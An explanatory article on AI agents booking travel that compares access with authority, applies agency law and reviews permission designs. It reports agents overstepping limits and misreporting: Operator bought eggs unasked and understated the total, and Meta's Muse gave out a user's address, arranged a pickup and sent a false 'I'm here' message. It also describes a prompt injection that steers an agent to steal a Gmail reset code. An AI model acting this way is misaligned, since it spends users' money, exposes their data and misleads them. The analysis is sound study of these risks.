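# Letting AI agents book travel: access, permission and confirmation

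## How an AI agent books a trip, step by step

An AI agent that books travel takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out on airline and hotel websites, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only make suggestions. It is usually a browsing agent, an AI system that operates websites for a user by reading, clicking, typing and submitting forms on the same pages a person would use. The AI model receives the current page as text or a screenshot and picks an action, such as clicking a date in a calendar. It then receives the resulting page and picks another action, repeating this until it finishes or gets stuck.

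Some agents run in the browser on the user's computer, where the user may already be signed in to an airline or a hotel chain. Others, including OpenAI's current service, run on a remote machine. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the service's browser stores its own cookies and sign-ins, does not import any from the user's device, and can continue working after the user shuts the laptop.

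The available products change quickly. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an early version of an agent with its own browser for Pro subscribers in the United States. In July the company merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) listed planning and booking travel among its uses. Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, followed in October 2025. OpenAI has since retired all three. The Operator site is gone, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now says the agent is no longer available and points users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser. Atlas was due to shut on August 9, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). Google added auto browse to Chrome in January 2026, at first only for paying subscribers in the United States, as The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome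 AI agent is supposed to book trips* reported, and still offered it in July. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, with a free tier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). On September 29, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents whose advertised tasks include travel arrangements, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. Both were available in early December, when Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) described dots reaching OpenAI's $20-a-month plan and named Muse as a free rival.

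### The Lisbon booking

In this hypothetical example, a traveller in Chicago asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel there. The traveller has an airline account with a saved credit card. The job has nine steps, and the agent does most of them twice, once for the flight and once for the room.

The first step is to choose a website and search it. In auto browse, the traveller approves a plan and Gemini, Google's AI model, then picks the sites, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity, has sent flight searches and bookings through Expedia unless the user specified otherwise, under a partnership described in Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*. The agent enters the cities and dates and reads the results. The search leaves nothing for the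 traveller to undo, apart from a search history and any personal information the agent passes to the site.

Reading carries its own risk, called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or message to make an agent follow them instead of its user. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that has access to the user's calendar and email and is looking for a restaurant for a group dinner. It finds a comment on a web page with instructions to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site. A page of Lisbon hotel reviews could contain a similar comment, and the traveller might never see it because an attacker can put the text in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

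The agent then compares the options, which still only involves reading. It looks at times, stops, bag allowances and prices for flights, and at location, nightly rate and cancellation deadline for hotels. It produces a shortlist, which the traveller can discard. A mistake costs no money at this stage, but it can carry through to the booking. If the agent takes the return date from the wrong column, that date ends up on the ticket unless somebody notices. The Decoder cites a December 2025 test by The Verge in which no AI browser handled complex tasks reliably. That test predates auto browse, Muse and dots, so it is a poor guide to how often today's agents make mistakes.

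Next the agent chooses a fare and adds the flight to a basket on the airline's site. The traveller can empty the basket at any time before paying. After that, whether they can get their money back depends on whether the agent chose a cheap non-refundable ticket or a flexible one. Hotel rates work the same way. A traveller who approves the total without looking at the fare conditions still accepts them.

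To sign in, the agent needs the traveller's password, or at least the use of it. Products handle this differently. In OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, the traveller types the password into a form that the model cannot read. Either way, once signed in, the agent can see the traveller's profile and loyalty balance and can use a stored card. The traveller can end this access by signing out, but that does not erase anything the agent has already read.

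Next, the agent fills in the traveller's details: full name as in the passport, date of birth, phone number, email and perhaps passport number. It takes these from the account or from what the traveller has told it, then submits the form. Anyone can correct a typing error before submission, but afterwards the airline has the data and the traveller cannot take it back. Submitting the form is the first clearly consequential action in the booking, meaning one that changes something outside the conversation, such as paying, sending, sharing data or accepting terms. Google includes submitting web forms among the actions for which auto browse aims to get a confirmation, a pause in which the agent shows a proposed action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it.

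Before the payment page, most airlines offer extras such as a window seat, a checked bag or travel insurance, and the agent accepts or declines each one. An accepted extra raises the total, but the traveller can remove it before paying. If the agent declines a checked bag the traveller wanted, adding one at the airport may cost more. The traveller asked for a flight and three nights without mentioning bags or seats, so the agent has to guess or ask.

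Accepting the terms, which include the fare rules and the airline's contract with its passengers, takes one click on a box. The traveller will probably not read these terms, though the agent can read them in full in seconds. The box can easily be unticked until the purchase goes through, after which the terms bind the traveller. Auto browse may ask for a take-over at this step, meaning that the user performs it personally, as with signing in or paying. Google groups accepting terms of service with creating an account and finalising a financial transaction.

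Until payment, the traveller can still walk away by closing the tab, although two companies will already have some of their personal data. The agent reads the total and the card on file, and one more click makes the payment and creates the reservation. OpenAI counts confirming a booking and making a payment among the actions that "could be hard to reverse". For the Lisbon trip, how hard depends on the fare and room rate chosen several steps earlier. Current products involve the user at this point, though in different ways. With dots, the user approves every purchase, as Keverenge reports, and Muse checks with the user before buying, according to Meta (2026). In auto browse, the user has to press the buy button themselves, as 9to5Google (2026) noted at its launch.

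Separate checkouts for the flight and the room can also leave the traveller with only one of them. If the agent buys a non-refundable flight and the last affordable room sells in the meantime, the traveller has a flight to Lisbon but no affordable place to stay. Reserving a cancellable room first would avoid most of that risk. A person might do this without thinking, but an agent that follows the order of the request would buy the flight first.

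Finally, the agent reads the confirmation page, and the confirmation email if it has access to the inbox, and gives the traveller the booking number. This step leaves nothing to undo unless the agent also adds the trip to a calendar or forwards the itinerary to someone. The traveller still has a reason to open the airline's own email, because Google warns that auto browse can mistakenly confirm that a task is done.

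### Being able to pay and being allowed to

When the traveller signed in, the agent gained access to a saved card. Access is what the agent can technically reach, including logged-in accounts, saved cards, email, files and personal data. It differs from authority, which is what the user has allowed the agent to do, whether stated or fairly implied by the request.

Suppose the Chicago traveller had only asked the agent to find the cheapest return flight to Lisbon in May and check whether their miles would cover it. To check the miles, the agent has to sign in to the traveller's account. It could then buy the ticket in a few clicks with a working card, and the site would process the order like any other. The agent has the access it needs to buy the ticket but not the authority, because the traveller never agreed to a purchase.

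An agent may also have the traveller's permission to book but be unable to finish, for example because the card has expired or the airline's site blocks automated browsers.

Some products have separate settings for what an agent can access and what it can do. In OpenAI's cloud browser, permission to visit a website is separate from approval of a consequential action, so a traveller who lets the agent into the airline's site has not agreed to let it buy anything. Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their email or may also send messages for them. Such settings reduce the risk that an agent will act without approval, but don't eliminate it. Google has its own pauses and take-overs, but still warns that auto browse might complete a purchase without the user's permission.

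### A flight on Southwest

A reporter for the trade publication Travel Weekly tried the whole sequence in mid-October, probably in 2025, judging by the products the article mentions. The reporter searched for flights in Perplexity, which returned the options in conversational form, and chose one. Having already logged in to Southwest in the Comet browser, the reporter then asked Comet's assistant to book the flight on Southwest's website.

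The agent worked through the pages while the reporter watched. It chose the flight and fare class, filled in the personal details, and stopped so the reporter could check the booking. It then completed the purchase with the credit card stored in the reporter's account with Rapid Rewards, Southwest's loyalty programme. Southwest's confirmation email arrived moments later.

The Southwest booking was a single success on one site, with a user who had already compared the options and was watching the screen. An agent would have to do more for the Lisbon trip, which involves two sites, two payments and a hotel the traveller hasn't chosen. Still, the agent in the Southwest booking had the access to buy from the first click, because the account was open and the card was on file.

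Comet paused before the purchase because the reporter had asked it to. The article leaves open whether Comet would have stopped before charging the card if the reporter had only told it to book the flight. By contrast, OpenAI spokesperson Leah Seay Anise told Travel Weekly that the company's ChatGPT agent, from the same period, had the user take over for sensitive steps such as payment.

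## What a request to "book a flight" authorises

A traveller can ask for a flight in one sentence, but booking it takes dozens of clicks, and the request mentions few of them. The agent has to work out which ones the traveller has agreed to. The same problem arises when one person acts for another, and courts have long dealt with it under the law of agency.

### Express and implied authority

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the main rules. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and US courts often follow its summaries, although they are not legislation. Agency begins when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally in the principal's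 interest.

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority for a step if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it. A preference the traveller never mentioned or showed therefore doesn't limit the agent. A sincere but careless guess gives no authority, because the belief must be reasonable. The test applies at the moment of acting, so a traveller who regrets the purchase the next day can't withdraw the authority retrospectively.

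Section 2.02, reproduced on the law textbook site Open Casebook, extends authority to whatever the principal's words or conduct imply and to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Lawyers call what the principal puts into words express authority, and the rest implied authority. In the textbook's example, a car owner asks someone to repair the brakes. The owner doesn't need to authorise the half-inch socket or the direction in which to turn it, but the request hardly covers opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering brake parts falls between the two, and the textbook leaves open whether the request covers it.

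Implied authority can include accepting a contract. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about homeowners whose roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the packaging, and the court held that those terms applied to the homeowners. An agent that ticks the box for an airline's conditions is in a similar position to the roofers. Nobody can buy the ticket without accepting the conditions, so a request to book it normally authorises the agent to accept them.

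None of this makes an AI system an agent in law. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook says that a machine or computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as an intermediary. The book predates today's browsing agents, but the difficulty remains because, under the Restatement, an agent must consent and owe loyalty, and nobody can sue a program for disloyalty. The rules are useful for analysing requests, but they don't settle who is legally bound by a wrong booking. Because it is also unclear whether an AI model believes anything, the test becomes whether a careful human assistant, with the same message and background information, would have concluded that the traveller wanted this step.

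### Six decisions about one ticket

Suppose the Chicago traveller has already given a return date and now types "book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on May 12". The traveller has specified the purchase, the destination, the date and a preference for a low price, but the agent still has to interpret the date. Flights from Chicago to Lisbon usually leave in the evening and land the next morning, so May 12 could be the day of departure or of arrival. Most people would mean departure. If the agent then books the hotel from May 12 as well, the traveller pays for a hotel night but spends it on the plane.

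The cheapest fare probably doesn't include a checked bag. Booking it fits the stated request, because the traveller asked for the lowest price and didn't mention luggage. But if the agent can see that the traveller checked a bag on each of their last five trips, a careful assistant would compare prices with a bag included. A $520 fare plus $150 for a bag both ways costs more than a $600 fare that includes one. Some travellers would expect the agent to work that out, while others would say that they asked for the cheapest flight and are packing light this time.

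Suppose the $520 fare rises by $35 before the agent reaches the payment page. If the traveller hasn't seen a price and the flight is still the cheapest, the request implies permission to pay the extra, since it set no limit. If another flight now costs less, the agent has to switch. If the traveller has agreed to $520, they haven't agreed to $555. Someone on a tight budget might not want the agent to pay the extra, but many people still would, because they'd rather lose $35 than lose the seat while the agent waits for a reply.

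The agent may find an even lower price by combining two airlines on separate tickets, one to Boston and another from there to Lisbon. This is outside the request, despite the word "cheapest". On a single ticket, the airline generally has to rebook a passenger who misses a connection because the first flight was late. With separate tickets, the second airline can treat the traveller as a no-show, and they may have to buy a new seat at that day's price. Someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon would reasonably expect to hear about that risk first. But some experienced budget travellers choose to book this way, and would think an agent that ignored the option hadn't found the cheapest flight. Flying out with one airline and back with another arguably falls within the request, since there is no connection to miss.

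Travel insurance is the easiest of the six to judge. Buying it is outside the request because the traveller can fly without it, it raises the price, and it is a separate contract, usually with a different company. An assistant who thought it wise would mention it and leave the decision to the traveller. Even if the traveller bought insurance on every previous trip, that only gives the assistant a reason to ask whether to buy it again.

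Suppose the cheapest flight is with an airline where the traveller has no account. Joining the airline's loyalty scheme is free, but it creates an account, commits the traveller to another set of terms and gives the airline an address for marketing. Joining is outside the request if the airline sells the same fare to everyone, but arguably necessary to get the cheapest flight if members pay $20 less. A traveller who collects miles and one who hates marketing email would disagree about whether the agent should join, and the agent can't tell from the request which of them it is working for.

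The request implies permission to give the airline a passport number if the booking form requires one, since the traveller can't fly to Portugal without providing it at some point. Many airlines let passengers add it later, though, and an agent doesn't need to fill in an optional field. Giving the number to a price-comparison site would be outside the request, because the site can show fares without it. Some travellers like to enter everything at once, while others want their passport number in as few databases as possible.

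A fuller request leaves fewer of these decisions open. A reporter who tested Operator in 2025 for AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* named the airports, asked for direct flights only and ruled out no-frills airlines. The reporter also wanted dates that didn't clash with their children's college calendars, and left Operator to find the calendars. Those limits would have ruled out the connection in Boston and probably many of the most basic fares. When Operator was ready to book, it needed permission, a login and payment details, and the reporter stopped there. In a separate grocery test, Operator asked before replacing a brand of plant-based hot dogs.

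### Comparing hotels and booking one

A request to "compare hotels in Lisbon for three nights" authorises the agent to search, read and produce a shortlist. It doesn't authorise a purchase. It also doesn't authorise a reservation with free cancellation to hold a good price, because the hotel would still receive the traveller's name and usually a card number, and could charge the card if the traveller forgot to cancel.

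"Book a hotel in Lisbon for three nights" authorises a purchase, but it leaves the agent with more to decide than the flight request did. The traveller asked for the cheapest flight, so the agent could rank the results by price. A $60 room with a shared bathroom and a $400 suite would both fit the hotel request, which gives the agent no way to rank them. Past stays or a budget mentioned earlier might narrow the choice. If nothing does, a careful assistant would come back with a few options, because it could hardly know which one the traveller wanted.

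People also use vaguer verbs. "Find me a hotel" can mean a search to one person and a completed booking to another. "Sort out a hotel" suggests a booking. When the verb is this unclear, treating the request as a search does little harm, since the traveller can still tell the agent to book.

### Overreach

Overreach is an action beyond the task the user assigned, even if it looks helpful. An agent asked to compare hotels overreaches if it books the best one, even if the traveller would have picked the same one. Buying a requested ticket with the wrong return date is a mistake rather than overreach, because the traveller did ask for a ticket. Offering insurance isn't overreach either, and if the traveller says yes, the agent has authority to buy it.

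In action overreach, the agent does something the user didn't assign, such as buying insurance or emailing a hotel to ask for a late checkout. In data overreach, it reads, uses or passes on personal information that the task doesn't require. An agent might search the traveller's email for old hotel receipts to guess their budget, or give their passport number to a comparison site. Some steps are both, such as joining a loyalty scheme, which creates an account and hands over personal details.

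Unauthorised access to data is often harder to notice than an unwanted purchase, which appears on the card statement. A search through the traveller's inbox may leave nothing for them to see. It also can't be undone, whereas the traveller can ask for a refund on a purchase.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tested Operator in February 2025 and wrote about it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins to search the grocery delivery services, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

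Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs had cost $13.19. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator declined an offer of Instacart membership. It reported the purchase only afterwards, and gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

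Fowler's request to "find" eggs authorised only a search. The best argument for Operator is that someone who asks about delivery and supplies an address and logins probably wants the eggs to arrive. But Operator needed those details to look up prices anyway, and Fowler's remark about checking the final price showed that he was still comparing. Even if he did want the eggs delivered, the purchase was a poor fit, because a priority fee makes little sense for someone who wants the cheapest option.

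OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which should have required a confirmation before any purchase. It promised stricter confirmation rules and better detection of ambiguous requests, where the model should ask the user. But a confirmation could still have misled Fowler, because Operator's figure of $19.68 was $11.75 too low.

Fowler also asked Operator to look in his Comcast account and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan". This time it reported a plan and left the decision to him. The two requests were worded much the same, so wording alone doesn't explain why Operator bought the eggs.

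### The keyboard sale

Meta's agent, Muse, is a harder case because the user had given it broad permissions. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who regularly reviews consumer technology, let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He went into the experiment "like a guinea pig", he said in an interview in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026). Muse agreed a price for his keyboard with a buyer, gave the buyer his home address and arranged a pickup, without Robb realising that anyone was coming.

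*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline from a screenshot of Muse's message to Robb. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although he wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer from Robb's account and suggested a new pickup date.

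Robb said that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had turned up. He had expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address. David Singleton of the Muse team replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote that in similar reports Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that this reply didn't explain what had happened to Robb, and that his screenshots didn't prove Muse had exceeded its permissions.

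In October, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reported that Meta had told Robb the address disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions. He had granted them when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. He had also put his pickup address in a template for Muse's replies to buyers. Robb's account and Meta's general statement could therefore both be accurate, since Muse may have asked for permission once, during setup, and not again before the pickup.

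Those permissions partly justify disclosing the address. Robb supplied it for buyers, and an assistant with the same template could reasonably have given it to someone who had agreed to buy the keyboard. The pickup is harder to defend, because somebody had to be at home and a careful assistant would have asked Robb whether he was free that evening. The message saying he was there was false, and no permission would have made it acceptable.

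Muse also made a clearer error on another of Robb's listings. Robb had set a minimum price, so Muse didn't need to infer what he would accept, but it apparently suggested that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the mistake.

On the Lisbon trip, the traveller might save a passport number for airline bookings and give the agent standing permission to fill in forms. The agent could then enter the number on a hotel site that asks for it, even though the traveller was thinking only of airlines when saving the number and granting the permission.

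### Inferring permission from context

An agent has to infer some permissions, because if the traveller had to approve every click on the calendar, booking the flight themselves would be quicker. Fowler complained that Operator hadn't asked about the eggs, but also counted its constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations.

Frequent questions can also make the answers less reliable. According to Axios, Meta executives said at Muse's launch that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which can undermine safety. Meta designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Context can also be a better guide than the literal words of a request. An agent that knows the traveller always checks a bag can find the trip that is cheapest with baggage fees included.

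The objection to inferring what a traveller wants is that it replaces consent with a prediction. If an agent buys insurance because it estimates a 90% chance that the traveller would want it, the traveller still hasn't agreed to the purchase. If many agents follow the same rule and the estimate is right, one traveller in ten pays for a policy they would have refused. The other nine are probably content, but they didn't get to compare policies or decide how much cover they needed.

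Human assistants make guesses too, but they have reasons to be careful that software lacks. They owe loyalty to the person they work for and may have to pay for the damage if they exceed their authority. An assistant who has worked for a traveller for several years also knows them far better than an agent making its first booking. The company behind the agent may earn more from a purchase than from a search, which gives it a reason to interpret requests broadly.

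This objection has little force against small steps such as using the airline's date picker, which need no separate consent. It is much stronger against new purchases, where the Restatement's test supports it. Implied authority covers what is necessary or incidental to the task, and insurance is neither, no matter how likely the traveller is to want it. An agent can therefore infer a lot about how to book the flight, but it has much less basis for inferring that the traveller wants to buy something else.

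Other steps, such as the two separate tickets or the members-only fare, may or may not be part of the task. The agent should ask before taking steps like these, because the traveller may be unable to undo them. Answering a question takes the traveller a few seconds, while a wrong guess could leave them with a non-refundable ticket they don't want or put their details in another company's database.

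Users can settle some of this in advance. Axios reported that Muse's permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. But a broad permission can leave the agent with as much to infer as a vague request. When Robb chose "always allow", he had no buyer, price or pickup time to consider.

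## What the agent can reach: logins, saved cards and personal data

The harm an agent can do under a broad permission, or after a prompt injection, depends on what it can reach. For the Lisbon trip, it could work in the traveller's own browser, in a separate browser on its maker's computers, or through a direct link to an account such as email. Each arrangement exposes different logins, cards and personal data, and many products use more than one.

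The booking itself needs only two websites, the personal details that their forms require and two payments. The agent needs the airline account only if the traveller wants to collect or spend miles, since airlines generally sell tickets to people without one.

### The traveller's own browser

When someone signs in to a website, the site leaves a small file, a cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so the site recognises the person without asking for the password again until they sign out or the cookie expires. An agent in the same browser can use every account that is still signed in. Google warns that auto browse has access to the same sites as the user, including those where they are signed in.

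In the Lisbon booking, the agent would find the traveller already signed in to the airline account, which has a saved card. The same browser might also be signed in to a bank, an employer's email, a doctor's portal and several shops with cards on file. The browser itself may also store cards and fill them in on other checkout pages, so the agent might be able to pay a hotel where the traveller has no account.

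Google says it restricts Gemini to the sites and actions relevant to the task, but the traveller's other logged-in sessions stay open, and Google doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will always work. If the traveller isn't signed in to the airline's site, Gemini can ask to use a login from Google Password Manager, which signs in without giving Gemini the password.

An agent can also run on the user's computer without using their usual browser. OpenAI says the ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that keeps its own state, so a traveller could sign in to the airline there and sign in to their bank only in Chrome. The app can also work in the user's own Chrome, and OpenAI gives the user a list of allowed websites to review.

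### A remote browser

A remote browser isn't signed in to any accounts when it starts. OpenAI's cloud browser, which both ChatGPT Work and dots use, can reach the traveller's bank account only if the traveller signs in to the bank there. At launch, the browser couldn't reach any account because OpenAI didn't yet support signing in. OpenAI added sign-in on August 25, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. Before the browser shows its sign-in form, a second AI model checks the request and the web address for signs of phishing, in which a fake site collects people's passwords.

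Dots have also been able to use saved logins since December 2, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which cites OpenAI's release notes. The login can come from ChatGPT's password manager, the phone's password manager or 1Password, a separate service that stores passwords in an encrypted vault. With 1Password, the traveller picks the airline login, checks the address and approves. OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password.

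Hiding the password stops the model from repeating it in a chat or typing it into a fake airline site. But Vargas (2026), writing about a similar service for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys*, pointed out that the protection ends after login. Once inside the Lisbon traveller's account, the agent could reach past and future trips, the miles, the saved card and perhaps family members' passport details. It could also change or cancel a different trip. Airline sites don't usually offer a login that only allows buying one ticket.

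The agent can also stay signed in after the booking is made. The traveller approves the login once, and the cloud browser stays signed in until the session expires. Notebookcheck notes that the cookie is stored on a computer at OpenAI and is enough to enter the account without the password or a second factor such as a texted code. If the traveller books in December, the agent may still be able to open the airline account in January. Signing out on the traveller's laptop normally ends only the laptop's session. To sign the agent out, the traveller has to clear the airline's cookies in ChatGPT's settings.

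Clearing cookies doesn't delete a dot's memories. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot shares memories with ChatGPT and that users can't currently view, delete or directly change individual dot memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but the dot keeps the memories it already has. If a dot has stored from the Lisbon booking that the traveller will be away for three nights in May, the traveller can't delete that individual memory.

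Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use the traveller's own Chrome or a remote browser. In the traveller's Chrome, it can reach every site the traveller can, but the computer has to stay awake. If the traveller shuts the laptop partway through a booking, Spark may switch to a remote browser, where it has to stop at any login page until the traveller takes over. Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark needs to browse on a device, and Spark asks again before each task that involves browsing.

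### An account link

An agent can read email or a calendar without a browser if the user has linked the account. Most links use OAuth, a standard that lets the user approve a list of permissions with the account provider, such as Google. The provider then gives the agent's maker a digital key for those permissions without revealing the password. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the requested permissions before approving a connection.

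For the Lisbon trip, a calendar link would let the agent check that the dates are free, and an email link would let it read the hotel's confirmation. Both links usually expose far more than the agent needs. Permission to read email generally covers the whole mailbox, including medical letters, bank statements and other people's messages. It can also give access to other accounts, because many websites send password-reset links by email. That is why the planted comment in OpenAI's restaurant example was a request for a reset code from Gmail. A calendar may show who the traveller is meeting and when their home will be empty, although the agent only needs to know which days are free.

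The traveller also has to set an agent's permissions before knowing which ones it will need. *Authorization use cases* (Chen et al., 2026), an Internet standards draft, says that OAuth mainly assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed set of permissions in advance. An agent may keep working long after that approval and break a request such as "plan my business trip" into many steps. When the traveller links their inbox, neither they nor the agent knows which messages the booking will require, so it is easiest to grant access to the whole inbox.

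A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that the user chooses which apps to connect and can add Custom Rules about how the dot acts.

OpenAI also offers a Lockdown Mode setting that limits ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services. It has been available on personal accounts since June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. It is meant to block the last step of a prompt injection, in which the agent sends stolen data to the attacker. It may be too restrictive for booking a hotel, which also involves sending personal data to an outside site.

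### Least privilege

Security engineers judge an agent's access by least privilege, the principle that a program should be able to reach only what it needs for its task. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems.

For the Lisbon trip, under least privilege, the agent would use a remote or otherwise separate browser logged in only to the airline's site. It would book the hotel without an account. The traveller would enter the card details, leave their inbox and calendar unlinked, and clear the airline's cookies once the booking number arrived. OpenAI similarly advised users of its retired ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps the task needed and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions.

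Such an agent would know less about the traveller. It couldn't see from old receipts that they always check a bag, or from the calendar that they have a meeting on the morning of the return flight. The traveller would have to mention these things or answer more questions. For one trip, that seems worthwhile, since it takes a few minutes and keeps a whole mailbox private.

A user who wants an agent to find things to do on its own has to grant it more access than any single task requires. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A dot could watch the Lisbon hotel's rate in the same way. To do that, it needs to know about the purchase and keep that information for weeks, and nobody can predict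 which of the user's purchases will matter.

### What current products allow

The table compares six agents. Some work in more than one of the ways above.

| Product | Where it works | How it signs in | What the user can limit | How the user withdraws access | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots | Remote browser at OpenAI, plus linked apps | With a saved login the user approves, or a password typed into OpenAI's form | Ask about each new site, let ChatGPT check the address, or allow every site; choose which apps to link | Clear a site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings; disconnect an app | Xcelcor, quoting OpenAI, December 3, 2026 |
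| Gemini in Chrome | The user's own Chrome | Uses open sessions, or Google Password Manager with permission | Which sites Gemini may sign in to; which apps to connect | Delete a site from the sign-in list; turn off browsing in Chrome's settings | Google, undated help page |
| Gemini Spark | The user's own Chrome or a remote browser | As above in Chrome; in the remote browser, the user signs in | Whether Spark may browse on a device; confirmation for each browsing task | Turn off browsing for the device; cancel the task in Spark | Google, undated help page |
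| Claude in Chrome | The user's own Chrome, through an extension | Uses open sessions; 1Password can supply a login | In manual mode, the user approves a plan that names the websites | Sign out of the site in Chrome, or remove the extension | Anthropic, undated help page; Vargas, July 2026 |
| Comet | Perplexity's browser on the user's computer | Uses accounts the user has opened in Comet | Which accounts to open there | Sign out of the site in Comet | Travel Weekly, probably October 2025 |
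| Muse | Accounts the user connects, such as email or Facebook Marketplace | Through those connections | Read email only, or also send; permission for one task, service, transaction or period | A permission with a time limit lapses by itself | Meta and Axios, September 2026 |

For Claude in Chrome and Comet, the withdrawal column gives the usual browser remedy, which works because both agents rely on browser sessions. In October, 1Password announced a service for more agents, including Muse and dots (Dent, 2026, *1Password will let you hand your data security over*).

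*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users configure the agent's scope. The sample covers many kinds of agent, and a scope setting may not be precise enough for a booking. For example, a traveller can allow or block a dot's access to the airline's site, but the site permission can't limit it to viewing the miles balance.

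### Twenty-one proposed permission systems

Researchers have proposed finer controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 with concrete designs for adapting an agent's permissions to the individual user's needs. Eight were peer-reviewed publications, 12 were preprints and one was open-source software without a paper.

One argument for individual permissions is that no single company rule suits every user. For example, a company could program its agent to send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would frustrate a user who books through a specialist travel service, and it would be too permissive for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details.

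Michael and Roesner compared how each system collects the user's wishes, turns them into rules and enforces those rules. In six systems, the user can write a policy in ordinary language, such as "only give my passport number to the airline". Five others predict a policy from the request or other context instead of asking for one, which saves effort but again means guessing what the traveller would have agreed to. Others offer fixed choices like those for phone apps, or a specialised rule language that few travellers would want to learn.

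The review found three recurring aims. Twelve systems are designed to reduce the user's effort. Eleven define their rules formally, so that "the airline" has a precise meaning. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, which usually means that ordinary code checks each action and gives the same answer every time. An AI model doing the check might allow the passport number one time and block it another, and a planted instruction might influence it.

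None of the 21 fully achieves all three aims. The passport rule illustrates some of the difficulty. If the traveller writes it in English, something has to translate it into code, and an AI translator may misread it. Writing the code directly avoids this risk, but booking the flight by hand would be quicker. Michael and Roesner nevertheless think a system could combine all three aims, because several already combine two. AC4A and PRUDENTIA come close. AC4A lets users write policies in ordinary language or choose from a list, but doesn't define its rules formally. PRUDENTIA defines its rules formally, but asks the user to decide whenever an action would break its default rules, which could mean a lot of questions.

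One of the systems, MiniScope, applies least privilege by using a mathematical solver to find the smallest set of permissions that will do the job. For the Lisbon trip, such a method might choose access to free and busy times rather than the full calendar, if the calendar service offered both.

Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two more learn from what the user allows or refuses but provide no way to prevent or undo this learning. A traveller who once let such an agent send a passport number to a hotel could find that it later sends the number to other hotels without asking.

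Nearly all the designs also assume the company running the agent can be trusted. Only one, GAAP, is meant to keep private data from that company as well. The others mainly guard against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes, and six don't specify what they guard against. In a remote browser, anything the agent reads from the airline account passes through the company's computers, and most of these designs would do little to protect it there.

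### Five commercial agents in May and June 2026

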